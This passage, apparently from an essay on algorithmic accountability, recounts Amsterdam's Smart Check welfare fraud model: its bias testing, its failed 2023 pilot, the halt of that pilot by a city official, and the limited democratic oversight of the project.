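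Amsterdam published far more about its Smart Check model, which used 15 facts about each welfare applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to decide which applications deserved investigation. The city promised "meaningful human intervention" in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch algorithm register. One employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision. Staff would also get training and written instructions to counter automation bias.

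The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city changed the weight of cases in the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. In a live pilot on almost 1,600 applications in 2023, the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

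Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could have flagged fewer people by raising the model's threshold. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The new bias was harder to explain than the number of flags. The project manager wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. The three layers of human review did not persuade him to continue, which suggests that promising human review is not always enough to keep a flawed tool in use.

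Amsterdam met much of Green's first stage by testing the model and measuring its caseworkers' biases, but it did not meet the second. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that a council of benefit recipients and advocates asked the city to drop the experiment in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin and had no vote on it. The city estimates it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for consultants.

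After the pilot, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. Amsterdam's tests had shown that they, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.
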